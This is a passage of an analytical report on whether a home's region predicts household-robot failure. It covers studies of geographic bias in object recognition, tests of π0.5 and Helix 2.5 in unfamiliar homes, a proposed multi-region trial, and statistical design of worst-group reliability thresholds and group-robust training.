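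Buyers would also need to know what each chore includes. AVSC, an industry consortium for automated vehicles, argues that an ODD is part of a product's design and that outsiders generally can't specify it well. If robot makers take the same view, one company's "tidying" might include picking up bedding and another's might not, and buyers could compare the two only if the companies agreed on definitions.

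The compromise works best where the robot can see everything that would make a chore unsafe. Folding clothes at a table nearly meets this condition, since the robot can check the table, the light and the garment before it begins. Tidying a floor doesn't meet it as long as the robot can't tell a heap of bedding from a sleeping child. Cooking on the free-standing ring would stay off the list until someone had inspected the hose.

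## Whether a home's location predicts robot failure

Regional validation assumes that a maker that can't list every dangerous feature of a home can use the home's location as a rough substitute. This works only if a robot that does well in California is noticeably more likely to fail in, say, Chennai, and if it fails because of something that many homes in Chennai share. Researchers have studied a similar question about image recognition for years, but there is much less evidence on robots.

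### Recognising soap and stoves around the world

*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues at Facebook, 2019) tested six object-recognition systems on Dollar Street, the collection of household photographs on which *STAMP* later tested newer models. The photographs showed 117 kinds of object in 264 homes in 54 countries, and the collection gave each family's monthly income, adjusted for local prices. Five of the systems were commercial services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai, and the sixth was a network trained on public data. Human judges marked a system correct on a photograph if any of its five guesses matched the label.

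All six image-recognition systems did worse on pictures from poorer homes. Accuracy was about 10 per cent lower for families with less than $50 a month than for those with more than $3,500, and some systems had a larger gap. Differences between countries could be bigger. The systems were 15 to 20 percentage points more accurate on pictures from the United States than on those from Somalia or Burkina Faso. Some objects looked unfamiliar, such as soap in a Nepalese home, which Microsoft's service guessed was cheese, bread or cake. A tidying robot that made this mistake might put the soap in the fridge. Other objects were in unexpected places, such as a toothbrush in a home without a bathroom.

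Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) paid more than 4,500 people to photograph 40 kinds of object for *GeoDE*, a set of 61,940 pictures spread evenly over six world regions. When they tested CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with text, it recognised 85.8 per cent of the objects in European pictures and 78.7 per cent in African ones. For stoves, the figures were 95 per cent in the Americas and 67 per cent in East Asia. Recognition of 21 of the 40 kinds of object varied between regions by more than chance could plausibly explain, even after the team allowed for having tested so many.

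The photographers had instructions to use good light and keep the object in full view, so dim or cluttered rooms probably explain little of this gap. However, the team chose objects it expected to look different around the world. The gap would probably be smaller for a random selection of household objects.

Labels can also make the gap look larger than it is. Dollar Street files a straw mat under "bed" and a clay cooling pot under "refrigerator", so a system that correctly names the mat may get no credit. Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025) relabelled the pictures for their *Culture Affordance Atlas* and found that, in an average of 38 per cent of cases, the original label did not match the object pictured. When they described objects by their use, such as sleeping or cooking, the gap in CLIP's performance between richer and poorer homes narrowed by a median of 6 percentage points. A household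 robot would need to know both what an object is and what the family uses it for. If told to make the bed, it would have to recognise that the family sleeps on the mat and still handle it as a mat.

The systems that Facebook tested are long out of date, and CLIP dates from 2021. *STAMP*, which is more recent, found that better models had improved more on pictures from richer homes. It also predicted how models would rank on Dollar Street without using any Dollar Street pictures. The correlation between its predictions and the models' accuracy was 0.873 for high-income homes and 0.777 for low-income ones, where 1 would be a perfect match. Test results from elsewhere therefore gave a fair idea of which model would do best in poorer homes, though a less reliable one than for richer homes. A model's rank also doesn't show how much accuracy it loses in poorer homes.

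Robots may have different weaknesses from CLIP's. π0.5 started from a network trained on web images and text, so it could have inherited the web's bias towards Western homes. Helix 2.5 started from Index instead, so its weaknesses would depend on who contributed to Index's footage and who filmed the later demonstrations.

### Separating income from geography

If pictures from Somalia are hard to recognise, the cause could be the country or the families' poverty. Country and income are closely linked in the Dollar Street dataset, although DeVries and colleagues report results suggesting that income matters independently of country.

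*Exploring Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023), by Gustafson, Richards and colleagues at Meta, looked for the visual causes. Annotators compared about 14,000 of the pictures with typical pictures of the same kind of object and marked which of 16 factors differed. They marked an unusual texture in 10.2 per cent of pictures from low-income homes and 2.0 per cent of those from high-income homes. They did so in 7.8 per cent of pictures from Africa and 2 per cent of those from Europe.

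CLIP's accuracy fell by as much as 25.7 per cent between income groups. Its mistakes in low-income homes were most strongly associated with unusual textures, partly hidden objects and dark lighting. The kinds of object that varied most in appearance between income groups lost three times as much accuracy as those that varied least. This pattern was weaker between regions. Gustafson and colleagues stress that these associations do not prove what caused the mistakes.

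If dark rooms and half-hidden objects are what confuse a robot, its maker could discover the problem in San Francisco, where homes have them too, without testing in Africa. A lamp or a better camera could then fix it.

Income can't explain all the regional differences, though. CLIP recognised 79.9 per cent of the objects in GeoDE's East Asian pictures, hardly more than in the African ones, compared with 81.9 per cent in Southeast Asia and 84.4 per cent in the Americas. The East Asian pictures came mostly from China, Japan and South Korea, and those from the Americas mostly from Argentina, Colombia and Mexico. If household income were the main cause, the wealth of Japan and South Korea should have raised East Asia's figure well above the others. The comparison is rough, because people who take photographs for a few dollars may not have typical incomes for their countries. It still suggests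 that objects in prosperous homes can be hard for CLIP to recognise.

The gap also depends on the training data. Adding GeoDE pictures to a standard training set improved accuracy by 20.9 per cent on other GeoDE pictures and by 9.0 per cent on Dollar Street. IEEE Spectrum reported a gain of more than 50 per cent for one network after training on Dollar Street itself. Location predicts mistakes only in relation to a system's training data, so a robot trained mainly in Chennai might struggle in California. If a regulator classified southern India as a high-risk region for a particular robot, the next software update could make that classification outdated.

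### Robots in unfamiliar homes

These results cover recognition only. The clearest evidence on robots comes from π0.5 and Helix 2.5.

Physical Intelligence's training data for π0.5 included about 400 hours from mobile robots in roughly 104 homes, or just under four hours per home. In the first phase of training, 97.6 per cent of the examples came from other sources, including robots fixed to tables, laboratory recordings and material from the web. The model then cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data, in runs of 10 to 15 minutes. Its developers consider it infeasible to cover every plausible kitchen simply by collecting more robot data, so they rely on the model applying what it learned from the other sources.

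An online summary, *Pi0.5 (pi-zero-point-five)*, reports that performance levelled off after about 100 training environments and that the tests in real homes took place in three rental homes in San Francisco. The levelling off could mean that the model had learned most of what varies between homes anywhere, or only most of what varies between homes like those three. In the second case, training on another flat in San Francisco would add little, while training on a first flat in Chennai might add a great deal.

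Figure's test of Helix 2.5 in September 2026 was larger. Adcock (2026), the company's chief executive, announced that Figure had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and used the robot there without any new training. Figure compared two versions of the software. Both learned the three chores from the same data, collected elsewhere, but only one had first trained on Index. 박 (2026) reproduces the results in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, a post on a Korean programming forum.

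| Chore | Conditions for success | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put toys away | All 13 to 15 toys in a basket, with up to a minute for each | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Fold towels | Four towels neatly folded and in a basket, with up to three minutes for each | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Make the bed | Both pillows and both top corners of the duvet in the top third of the bed, and the duvet smooth | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
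| All three | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's own text gives 9 per cent for the version without Index, although 35 out of 420 is 8.3 per cent.

According to Infobae, Figure fixed the scoring rules beforehand, and the scoring was blind. A robot that put away 14 of 15 toys failed. For each chore, Figure used the same version of the software in all 30 homes. It had set aside the test toys, towels and bedding, and an AI model and human reviewers checked that none of them appeared in the data for the chores.

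Only the first stage of training changed, so the gain is very probably due to Index. No test chore made up more than 1.90 per cent of Index, so the gain did not come from a dataset made up mostly of one chore, such as folding towels. However, 1.90 per cent could still be a lot of practice, since it would be about 800 hours of video a day at the upload rate when Index launched.

The test provides much less evidence about location, since every home was in the Bay Area. If the homes were unoccupied when Figure rented them, the robot encountered no families and little of their clutter. The sofas, beds and folding surfaces belonged to the homes, but Figure chose the toys, towels and bedding. Those items were new to the robot but may have been ordinary for California.

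Counting the chore as a success only when all 14 toys reach the basket could make a small regional difference look large. If each toy had the same, independent chance of reaching the basket, a 40 per cent success rate for the chore would mean about 94 per cent for each toy, because 0.94 to the power of 14 is roughly 0.4. If the rate per toy fell to 90 per cent in another country because the toys or floors there were less familiar, the robot would complete the chore only 23 per cent of the time. A family would notice the drop in completed chores, but an engineer would need the rate per toy to look for the cause.

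The tests of π0.5 and Helix 2.5, like OK-Robot's trial in New York, did not compare the same robot in different regions. They make failure abroad less certain than a strong supporter of regional testing might assume, but they don't show how much of its success rate a robot would keep there.

### What data from more places add

If location matters because of gaps in training data, collecting data in more places should help. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give some evidence for this in *TacClaw-Infinity*. They distributed 200 handheld grippers, fitted with cameras and touch sensors, to more than 20 organisations. People used them to record more than 10,000 hours of tasks in over 50 locations worldwide, including homes, laboratories and shops.

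To measure the benefit of recording at many sites, the team used recordings in which people had chosen their own tasks. It drew random samples of up to 300 hours, either from all the sites or from a single one, and counted the distinct action-object pairs in each. At 300 hours, the samples from all the sites contained an estimated 201 more pairs on average than those from a single site, with a plausible range of 60 to 335.

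That is a gain in variety, but geography may not be the reason for it. The sites also differed in who was recording, what their organisation was interested in and whether the recording took place in a shop or a laboratory. Thirty flats in one district of Chennai might have provided as many new pairs. The count also doesn't show whether a robot trained on the data would succeed in more places.

The pretraining experiments by Kareer's team had a similar limit, because they varied scenes, tasks and types of robot but did not test countries separately. Both studies support collecting more varied data, but a company could still waste money on footage from 50 countries if it left out most of the variation within each one.

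### Which differences are really regional

Location can predict failure even when it has no effect of its own. Let *r* be a region and *k* a kind of home, such as one with a free-standing gas ring. The robot's failure rate in the region is then

P(failure | *r*) = Σ P(*k* | *r*) × P(failure | *k*, *r*),

where the sum runs over all kinds of home. The first factor is how common each kind of home is in the region, and the second is how often the robot fails in that kind of home there.

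The invented robot puts down 95 per cent of pans correctly on built-in hobs and 60 per cent on free-standing rings. If 5 per cent of cooking in region A and 50 per cent in region B takes place on rings, the robot will succeed 93 per cent of the time in A and 78 per cent in B. Region predicts failure quite well, even though the robot performs equally well on rings in both regions. The maker could test it on rings in California, survey kitchens in B and calculate B's success rate without taking a robot there.

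Now suppose the robot also does worse on built-in hobs in B, putting only 85 per cent of pans down correctly. Something else about those kitchens must be causing the errors, perhaps heavier pans or a worktop at a different height. A survey of cookers would miss it, but a test in local homes would at least show that something was wrong. The case for regional validation depends largely on how often this happens.

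Deciding which features belong in which group takes some guesswork without robot results from several regions. Room size probably only looks regional. Homes in Chennai may be smaller on average than those in California, but a San Francisco studio can be smaller than a farmhouse in Tamil Nadu. A robot can also measure doorways in any home. The same goes for poor light and clutter.

Location gives some indication of how common free-standing cooking rings are, since the one- and two-burner stoves in GeoDE came mainly from Africa and Southeast Asia. But a wealthy family in Chennai may have a built-in hob, and a student in California may cook on a camping stove. A maker that knows about rings can buy one and test a robot with it anywhere. It would be less likely to reproduce the way a family uses the ring, for instance on the floor with the hose running behind a rolled-up mattress.

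Appliance controls are more plausibly regional because manufacturers sell different models in different countries and print the buttons in local languages. A robot that can work an American washing machine may not understand a panel labelled in Korean. Even so, a company could buy popular Korean machines and test its robot on them in its own laboratory. It would need local help to find out which machines people own, including old models no longer sold.

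Living close to the floor is a local custom that rich and poor households can share. A prosperous family in Seoul and a poor one in Chennai may both sleep on bedding that they roll up in the morning. This affects a robot in several ways, including where it will find people's heads, what cloth on the floor is likely to be, and how low its arms must reach. If its arms can't reach that low, more training data won't fix the problem.

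Data processing could hide that problem. Zhu and colleagues checked whether three models of robot could physically reproduce the movements that people had recorded, and removed unsuitable recordings before training. Even the worst robot could reproduce 95 per cent of recorded positions with both arms. But if people in some regions work closer to the floor, a filter like this could remove more of their recordings. A count of collected hours would then overstate how much data from those homes was used to train the robot.

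The language spoken in a home depends more on the family than on the place, since a household in California may speak Tamil. A company can test whether its robot understands spoken Tamil without entering a home. But words can refer to different objects in different places, so a robot could translate "put the spices away" perfectly and still look for the wrong jars. The GeoDE team received too few pictures of stoves until it explained that any electric, gas or induction cooking surface counted. DeVries and colleagues found that searching a photo site for the same thing in English and in Hindi brought up visibly different pictures.

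π0.5's design helps to separate failures of understanding from failures of movement. The model first looks at the scene *o* and the request *l* and writes itself a short subtask *s*, such as "pick up the pillow". It then chooses a movement *a* to carry out that subtask:

π(*a*, *s* | *o*, *l*) = π(*a* | *o*, *s*) × π(*s* | *o*, *l*).

The family's request affects the movement only through the subtask the model writes. If the model mistakes occupied bedding for laundry and writes "pick up the blanket", even a perfectly executed movement could hurt the child underneath. Pictures of how people in the region sleep might prevent this mistake. With the gas ring, the model could write a sensible subtask but then push the pan too hard. Pictures would help less there, because they show little about how much force makes the ring slide.

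Touch sensors may help robots with problems such as loose burners in any region. In tests by Zhu and colleagues on stacking cups, sorting bottles and wiping vases, adding touch data raised π0.5's average success on three robots from 50 to 74 per cent. None of those tasks involved a cooker, but if touch data also helped with loose burners, better hardware could remove part of a regional gap without local data.

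### A trial to settle the question

A useful experiment would test the same robot, with the same software, in several regions. It would also need to separate the effect of location from those of income, objects and training data, which tests so far have not done.

The San Francisco Bay Area, Chennai and Seoul would be a reasonable choice of regions. Some prosperous families in Seoul sit or sleep on the floor, so including the city would help separate the effects of custom from those of poverty. In each region, researchers would recruit 30 occupied homes at random from an address list, spread over several income bands. They would use the same bands in every region, adjusted for local prices, as far as incomes overlap. Recruiting volunteers through the maker's website would be easier but would probably attract people with tidy homes and an interest in robots.

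The maker should test the same robots in every region, so that a worn motor in one machine is not mistaken for an effect of location. It would freeze the software and disable remote control, and a supervisor in the room could stop the robot. Figure's three chores would be a good starting point. To include the gas ring, the robot could also carry a pan of cold water from the family's cooker to where they eat, with the gas disconnected. A weighted dummy could replace the child under the bedding.

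The robot would handle a standard kit of toys, towels and pans that travels with it in half of the attempts, and the family's own things in the rest. If it did well in Chennai with the kit but badly with the family's belongings, the objects would be the likely cause. If it did badly with both, the room, the furniture or the light might be the cause. Researchers could then install a free-standing ring and floor bedding in some of the Californian homes. If the robot failed there too, it would have a problem with rings or bedding regardless of location.

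To test whether coverage is the cause, the maker would train two versions of the software on the same number of hours of footage, one with footage from southern India and one without. If the first version did better in Chennai and the two performed alike in California, local data would be closing the gap. Figure's comparison with and without Index shows that a company can run this kind of experiment, though training a large model twice is expensive.

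People from all three regions should agree on the scoring rules and judge the results. The human judges in the 2019 Facebook study all lived in the United States. Gustafson's team first used 12 annotators in Indonesia, who disputed the label on 18 per cent of the pictures. People may disagree just as often about whether a room is tidy or a sleeping mat is ready for the night.

Thirty homes in each region would be enough to detect a large difference in success rates but not a small one. Attempts in the same home tend to have similar results, so 14 attempts in one home provide less information than one attempt in each of 14 homes. If *m* is the number of attempts per home and ρ is the correlation between their results, the number of attempts needed grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With 14 attempts per home and a correlation of 0.1 (an assumed value), the factor is 2.3. The trial would have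 an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of about 15 percentage points between two regions if success rates were near 50 per cent. Detecting a gap of 10 points would require about 65 homes in each region, and detecting a gap of 5 points would require about 260.

The basic trial would need a manageable amount of robot time. If two software versions each made 14 attempts in each of 90 homes, there would be 2,520 attempts. Under Figure's time limits for its three chores, these would take at most about 430 hours, excluding time spent resetting rooms. But the trial would be far too small to compare rates of rare injuries.

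Figure could first run a cheaper experiment, measuring how accurately a model predicts actions in demonstrations from Chennai, Seoul and California. It has already trained four models on progressively larger parts of Index and measured their prediction error on data it had held back. The error fell so smoothly that Figure could forecast the largest model's result almost exactly from the smaller ones. In the regional test, a human operator would control the robot throughout and the model would only predict the next movement, so a bad prediction could not break anything. A much larger error in Chennai would be a warning. Similar errors in all three places would be less conclusive, because a robot acting alone can turn one small mistake into several more.

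Researchers analysing the full trial would first compare success rates by region, then adjust for income and for features such as cooker type, bedding and lighting. If the regional gap disappeared, a regulator could replace regional tests with tests of those features and a survey of how common they are. If much of the gap remained, an unlisted factor would be causing failures, and a test in local homes would be worth its cost. If success varied far more among homes within each region than between regions, location would still be a poor predictor of how well the robot would work in a particular home.

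## Setting a reliability threshold for the worst-served group of homes

A trial in several regions could show whether a robot does worse in Chennai than in California, but a regulator would still have to decide how well the robot must do before anyone may sell it. One option is to use results from the homes the robot serves worst as the basis for a release criterion (a condition, fixed in advance, that test results must meet before sale).

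### The minimum instead of the average

Suppose testers sort homes into groups, such as those with built-in hobs and those with free-standing gas rings. Let *R*(*g*) be the robot's true success rate in group *g*. Worst-group reliability is the lowest of these rates:

*R*_worst = min *R*(*g*), taken over all groups *g*.

Testers can't observe *R*(*g*) directly, so they calculate a lower confidence bound *L*(*g*) from their trials, using a method that puts the bound above the true rate at most 5 per cent of the time. The maker may sell the robot only if *L*(*g*) is above a threshold τ in every group. The bound can be much lower than the observed rate. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, uses a slightly stricter convention and gives a lower bound of 83.2 per cent for a robot that succeeds in all 20 trials.

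A robot can have a high average success rate and still serve some homes badly. If it completes 99 per cent of chores in 95 per cent of homes and 60 per cent of chores in the rest, its average is 0.95 × 99 + 0.05 × 60, or about 97 per cent. It would pass a threshold of 95 per cent even though it fails at two chores in five in one home in 20.

Wiesbrock gives a starker example, also with invented numbers. A detection system for driverless trains is allowed to miss a person on the track at most once in 100 million cases. It misses light-skinned people once in 10 billion cases and dark-skinned people twice in 100 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average is about one miss in 100 million, so the system roughly meets the requirement while missing dark-skinned people 200 times as often as light-skinned people. Wiesbrock concludes that testers must prove that the system meets the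 limit for each group separately.

One objection to using the worst-served group's success rate is that it ignores the group's size, so 50 unusual households could block sales to five million others. The maker can avoid this by excluding those 50 from the operational design domain, but then those households get no robot. A regulator could instead accept a lower success rate for small groups, a concession that is easier to defend for folding shirts than for carrying hot oil.

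### Failed chores and injuries

A release criterion needs a limit on dangerous events as well as a minimum success rate. It could require, for example, that in every group of homes the robot complete at least 90 per cent of chores and cause a dangerous event in fewer than 0.1 per cent.

A pass rate can conceal danger. In the simulated homes of ElMallah and colleagues, a run fails for an unnecessary intervention just as it does for a missed emergency. The model that passed fewer tasks in the ten Swiss homes also made more prohibited interventions there, such as turning off a stove while someone was cooking. It made 15 in 174 runs, compared with none in 40 runs in the main house. The main-house result is limited evidence of safety, since a model that made such a mistake in 7 per cent of runs would still have about a one-in-20 chance of making none in 40.

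Testers can't ethically wait for real injuries, so they would have to count events that could cause one, such as a dropped pan, a collision above the pain limits, or a gripper closing on bedding with a dummy underneath. *Fostering Robots* (2025), a paper on studying robots in homes, proposes counting incidents per 100 hours. An hourly rate makes sense for falls, which can happen while the robot is waiting, but a rate per chore makes more sense for spills.

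### How many trials each group needs

If a robot fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, it gets through *n* trials without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, testers need enough failure-free trials to bring that probability down to 0.05 or less:

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials per group | Trials for 20 separate groups |
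|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 580 |
| 1% | 299 | 5,980 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 59,900 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 5,991,440 |

At ten minutes a trial, 20 robots working eight hours a day would finish the 59,900 trials in about nine weeks, which is expensive but possible. The trials in the last row, for an injury that happens once in 100,000 chores, would take the same robots 17 years. No maker could run that test before sale, so a regulator concerned about such rare injuries would have to rely on other evidence, such as limits on the robot's force, or block the chore.

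Robot researchers usually run far fewer trials, about 20 to 40 according to Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, warns that with ten trials a success rate near 50 per cent is uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way, and recommends at least 100 trials for claims about a single task. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review, also suggests about 100 real trials for each reported rate, and notes that some large benchmarks publish no confidence intervals. Comparing two robots takes more trials. According to *Physical AI*, telling a success rate of 60 per cent from one of 70 per cent requires about 356 independent trials of each robot. A maker could therefore follow good research practice and still have far too little evidence for a safety threshold.

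### Requiring every group to pass

If a robot must pass every test, adding more tests does not require making each one stricter. Researchers normally make that correction because every extra test is another chance of a false positive. But suppose a robot is unsafe only in homes with gas rings. To reach the market it has to pass the gas-ring test, which it does at most 5 per cent of the time, and adding 19 other tests cannot raise its chances. Statisticians call a requirement to pass every test an intersection-union test. *Safe to Stop?* (2026) uses one to certify AI agents that make medical diagnoses. For the same reason, a regulator could require robots to meet both the injury threshold and the chore threshold without adjusting either.

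However, this rule can reject good robots. A robot with a true failure rate of 0.1 per cent, a tenth of a 1 per cent limit, has a 74 per cent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. Its chance of doing so in all of 20 separate groups is 0.74 to the power of 20, or about 0.25 per cent. It would fail about six times on average in the 5,980 trials, and a single failure is enough to keep it off the market.

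Allowing a few failures in a longer test helps a great deal. Under every plan in the table below, a robot that fails 1 per cent of the time has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing a group.

| Failures allowed per group | Trials per group | Chance that the good robot passes one group | Chance that it passes all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 0.25% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 18% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 59% |
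| 3 | 773 | 99.2% | 85% |
| 4 | 913 | 99.8% | 95% |

Roughly tripling the trials makes the good robot nearly certain to pass. The number of trials needed rises steeply for a robot closer to the threshold. If its true failure rate is 0.5 per cent, it needs about 3,130 trials per group for a 95 per cent chance of passing each one, according to a formula that Wiesbrock gives for test planning. Even then, it would pass all 20 groups only 36 per cent of the time. In practice, makers would have to build robots with failure rates several times lower than the published threshold.

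A sequential test saves trials by letting testers stop early. They have to fix the stopping rules beforehand, because stopping whenever the score looked good would give a bad robot many chances to pass on a lucky streak. In a version of the test that Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s, set up for the same limit and the same good robot, the robot passes a group after 331 trials without a failure, and each failure adds about 255 trials. It is rejected immediately if it has three failures within the first 109 trials, and similar cut-offs apply later. The good robot would need about 440 trials per group on average, less than half as many as in the 913-trial plan, and would still pass all 20 groups about 95 per cent of the time. Most robots that failed in 5 per cent of trials would be rejected within about 100 trials.

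Roboticists have recently developed such tests for comparing two control programs. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025), the evaluator chooses an acceptable false positive rate and a maximum number of trials, then applies a rule after each pair of trials to determine whether to continue. *Physical AI* reports that a sequential test of this kind, with 10 to 50 trials, cut the number needed by up to 32 per cent. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the approach to measures more detailed than success or failure. For household robots, a tester could record how close the pan came to tipping, which gives some information even when nothing falls.

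Software updates are a further problem because, statistically, each one makes the robot a new robot. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) describes a test that can be repeated as data arrive, with a new control program adopted only when an upper bound on its safety cost is below a limit. However often the test is repeated, the chance of wrongly adopting an unsafe program stays below a level set for that test. A regulator could choose levels that add up to no more than 5 per cent over the product's life, for instance by starting at 2.5 per cent and halving the level with each update. For a 1 per cent limit, the first update would then need 368 failure-free trials per group and the tenth would need 988. This would be very burdensome for a company that updates its software every few weeks, unless the regulator exempted minor changes.

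### Many trials in few homes

All these calculations assume that trials are independent, but attempts in the same home are not. If the 420 attempts in Figure's test of Helix 2.5 were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its 56 per cent success rate would run from about 52 to 61 per cent. If each of the 30 homes had 14 attempts, and outcomes within a home had an assumed correlation of 0.2, the variance would be 1 + 13 × 0.2 = 3.6 times as large. The interval would widen to about 47 to 65 per cent, the same as for 117 independent attempts.

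More attempts in the same homes would hardly help. Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges*, derive a formula for the variance of an average success rate that carries over directly to homes:

variance = (σ² + *B*/*J*) / *K*.

Here *K* is the number of homes, *J* the number of attempts in each, σ² the variance in true success rates between homes, and *B* the variance due to luck in individual attempts. Increasing *J* shrinks only the second term. With a correlation of 0.2, the uncertainty would have stayed above about 8 points either way, however many times Figure repeated its chores in those 30 homes. One attempt in each of 420 homes would have reduced it to about 5 points.

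Gläßer's team tested two robots, one in Bonn and one in Zurich, on opening the doors and drawers of IKEA shelves that a computer program had arranged at random. In 568 trials, one robot, Spot, opened 88 per cent of drawers and the other, Stretch, opened 64 per cent. But Spot opened only 65 per cent on one small selection of arrangements, and Stretch opened 71 per cent on another, so a tester with few arrangements could have ranked Stretch above Spot. One person ran about 150 of the trials in three days. In homes, reaching a new site takes much longer than repeating a chore, so makers are tempted to run many trials in a few homes.

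Running many trials in only a few homes can miss rare dangers. Suppose that in 2 per cent of a group's homes the gas hose always lies where the robot catches on it, and that nothing goes wrong in the others. The group's failure rate is 2 per cent, twice the 1 per cent limit. If testers run 30 trials in each of ten homes, there is an 82 per cent chance that none of the ten has such a hose and the robot passes. If they run one trial in each of 299 homes, that chance falls to 0.24 per cent. A release criterion therefore has to specify a minimum number of homes as well as trials. *Fostering Robots* already counts its samples in homes, with 64 in each arm of a study to detect a medium-sized difference in a continuous measure.

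Testers can also measure the effect of clustering instead of assuming a correlation. *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026), which evaluates models that predict what happens next in a video, had 27,000 trials from only 704 videos. It draws 704 videos at random, allowing repeats, keeps all the trials from each, and recalculates the score. It repeats this 10,000 times and uses the range of the middle 95 per cent of scores as the confidence interval. Robot testers could draw homes in the same way. The method is unreliable for small groups, which the video study also had, and useless when there are no failures, because every redrawn sample also has none.

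### Choosing the groups

One obvious way to group homes is by the attributes in the tree used to write the ODD, such as cookers, floors, sleeping arrangements and residents. Grouping them by region as well can catch differences that the tree leaves out.

Each home belongs to many groups, which reduces the number of trials needed. With ten attributes of four values each there are 40 groups, but each trial counts towards ten of them, so 1,196 well-balanced trials would put 299 in every group. Putting 299 in each of the 720 pairs of values would take at least 4,784 trials. A single dropped pan would then count against 45 pairs, so a plan that allowed no failures would be unworkable. Real homes are also not spread evenly across the groups. If 1 per cent of a region's homes had a free-standing ring, a random sample would need about 29,900 trials to include 299 in such homes, so testers would have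 to look for them deliberately.

The rule protects only the groups that testers have named. If they had never thought of floor bedding, homes with it would be scattered among the other groups, and each group's average could hide them just as an overall average does. Choosing homes at random within each group helps somewhat, because a sample of 59 homes has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one from a type that makes up 5 per cent of the group. One home is too few to measure a success rate, but a tester who watches the robot reach for a sleeping mat may realise that homes with floor bedding need their own group. The new group then needs fresh trials, because testers who pick out a group after seeing the robot fail there will tend to overestimate how badly it does.

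Automated searches can also suggest groups. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) describes a program that varies features such as the positions of objects and cameras to find many different scenes in which the robot often fails. It leaves out scenes in which the robot always fails, to concentrate on the limits of what the robot can do. The program searches only the variables that engineers give it, so it might find that the robot fails when a pan is near the edge of a worktop, but not that some families have no worktop.

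Makers can cheat through their choice of groups. The pan-carrying robot in the earlier example fails a 90 per cent threshold because of its results on free-standing rings. If its maker merges rings and built-in hobs into a group called "gas cookers" and tests nine hobs for every ring, the rate becomes 91.5 per cent, and with enough trials the robot passes. A maker could also split homes into groups too small to test, then ask for an exemption.

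A maker could also get round the rule by repeating a failed test. An unsafe robot with a 5 per cent chance of passing has a 64 per cent chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts. The regulator would therefore need to fix the groups before testing, have someone other than the maker draw the sample of homes, and require a record of every trial, including abandoned ones. Similarly, Gläßer's team wants a central service to issue its shelf arrangements, to stop laboratories from reporting only their best results. A group too small to test should count as outside the ODD by default, so that makers gain nothing by splitting homes into very small groups.

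### Training for the worst group

If regulators judge robots by their worst group, makers have a reason to train them for it. Ordinary training minimises the average error, which a large group can dominate. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead looks for the settings θ that minimise the error in whichever group has the highest:

min over θ of max over *g* of *E_g*(θ),

where *E_g*(θ) is the average error on training examples from group *g*. As training proceeds, the algorithm gives more weight to the groups that are doing badly.

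In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) tried this on three tasks unrelated to robots. The first was to tell water birds from land birds in pictures where water birds usually appeared in front of water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a water bird on land. The second was to recognise blond hair, with few examples of blond men, and the third was to judge whether one sentence contradicted another.

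| Worst-group accuracy | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 86.0% |
| Hair colour | 41.1% | 41.1% | 88.3% |
| Sentences | 65.7% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

Group DRO alone helped little on two of the tasks because the networks were large enough to memorise their training examples. Once the training error was near zero in every group, there was no group left to prioritise, though the networks still did badly on new examples from the rare groups. Stopping the training early prevented this and improved accuracy for the rare groups. The other groups did slightly worse, and average accuracy was about 1 to 4 points lower than with ordinary training.

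Group DRO needed changes before it worked on robot data. In *Re-Mix*, Hejna, Bhateja and colleagues (2024) mixed real robot demonstrations with demonstrations whose movements they had replaced with random noise. When they scaled the movements in a common way, group DRO gave 94 per cent of the weight to the noise, because the error on the noise was always larger. They then changed the scaling and compared the network with a reference model already trained on the same data, so that the algorithm gave extra weight only to groups where the network did worse than the reference and therefore had room to improve. The groups were toy kitchens in one collection of demonstrations and types of robot in another. Robots trained with the resulting weights did 38 per cent better on average than those trained with equal weights, and 32 per cent better than those trained with weights chosen by experts.

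*ProMix* (Sima, Xue and Guo, 2026) does this with less computation by finding the weights with a small network and reusing them for larger ones. Its seven groups were combinations of robot and task, such as a particular arm inserting pegs. Success in the worst group rose from 51.4 to 68.5 per cent, and average success also rose, from 68.4 to 76.2 per cent. The worst group reached only 54.2 per cent without the reference model, and 48.7 per cent, below the result for equal weights, without a term that keeps the weights spread out. Nobody appears to have published a version in which the groups are kinds of home.

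Applying the algorithm to homes could create a safety problem. Suppose videos from one-room homes are so dark and cluttered that both the network and the reference model predict movements badly there. The algorithm would calculate little room for improvement and give those homes less weight, much as it would with noise. The robot would still rightly fail the release criterion in those homes, but the training method would do little to improve its predictions there.

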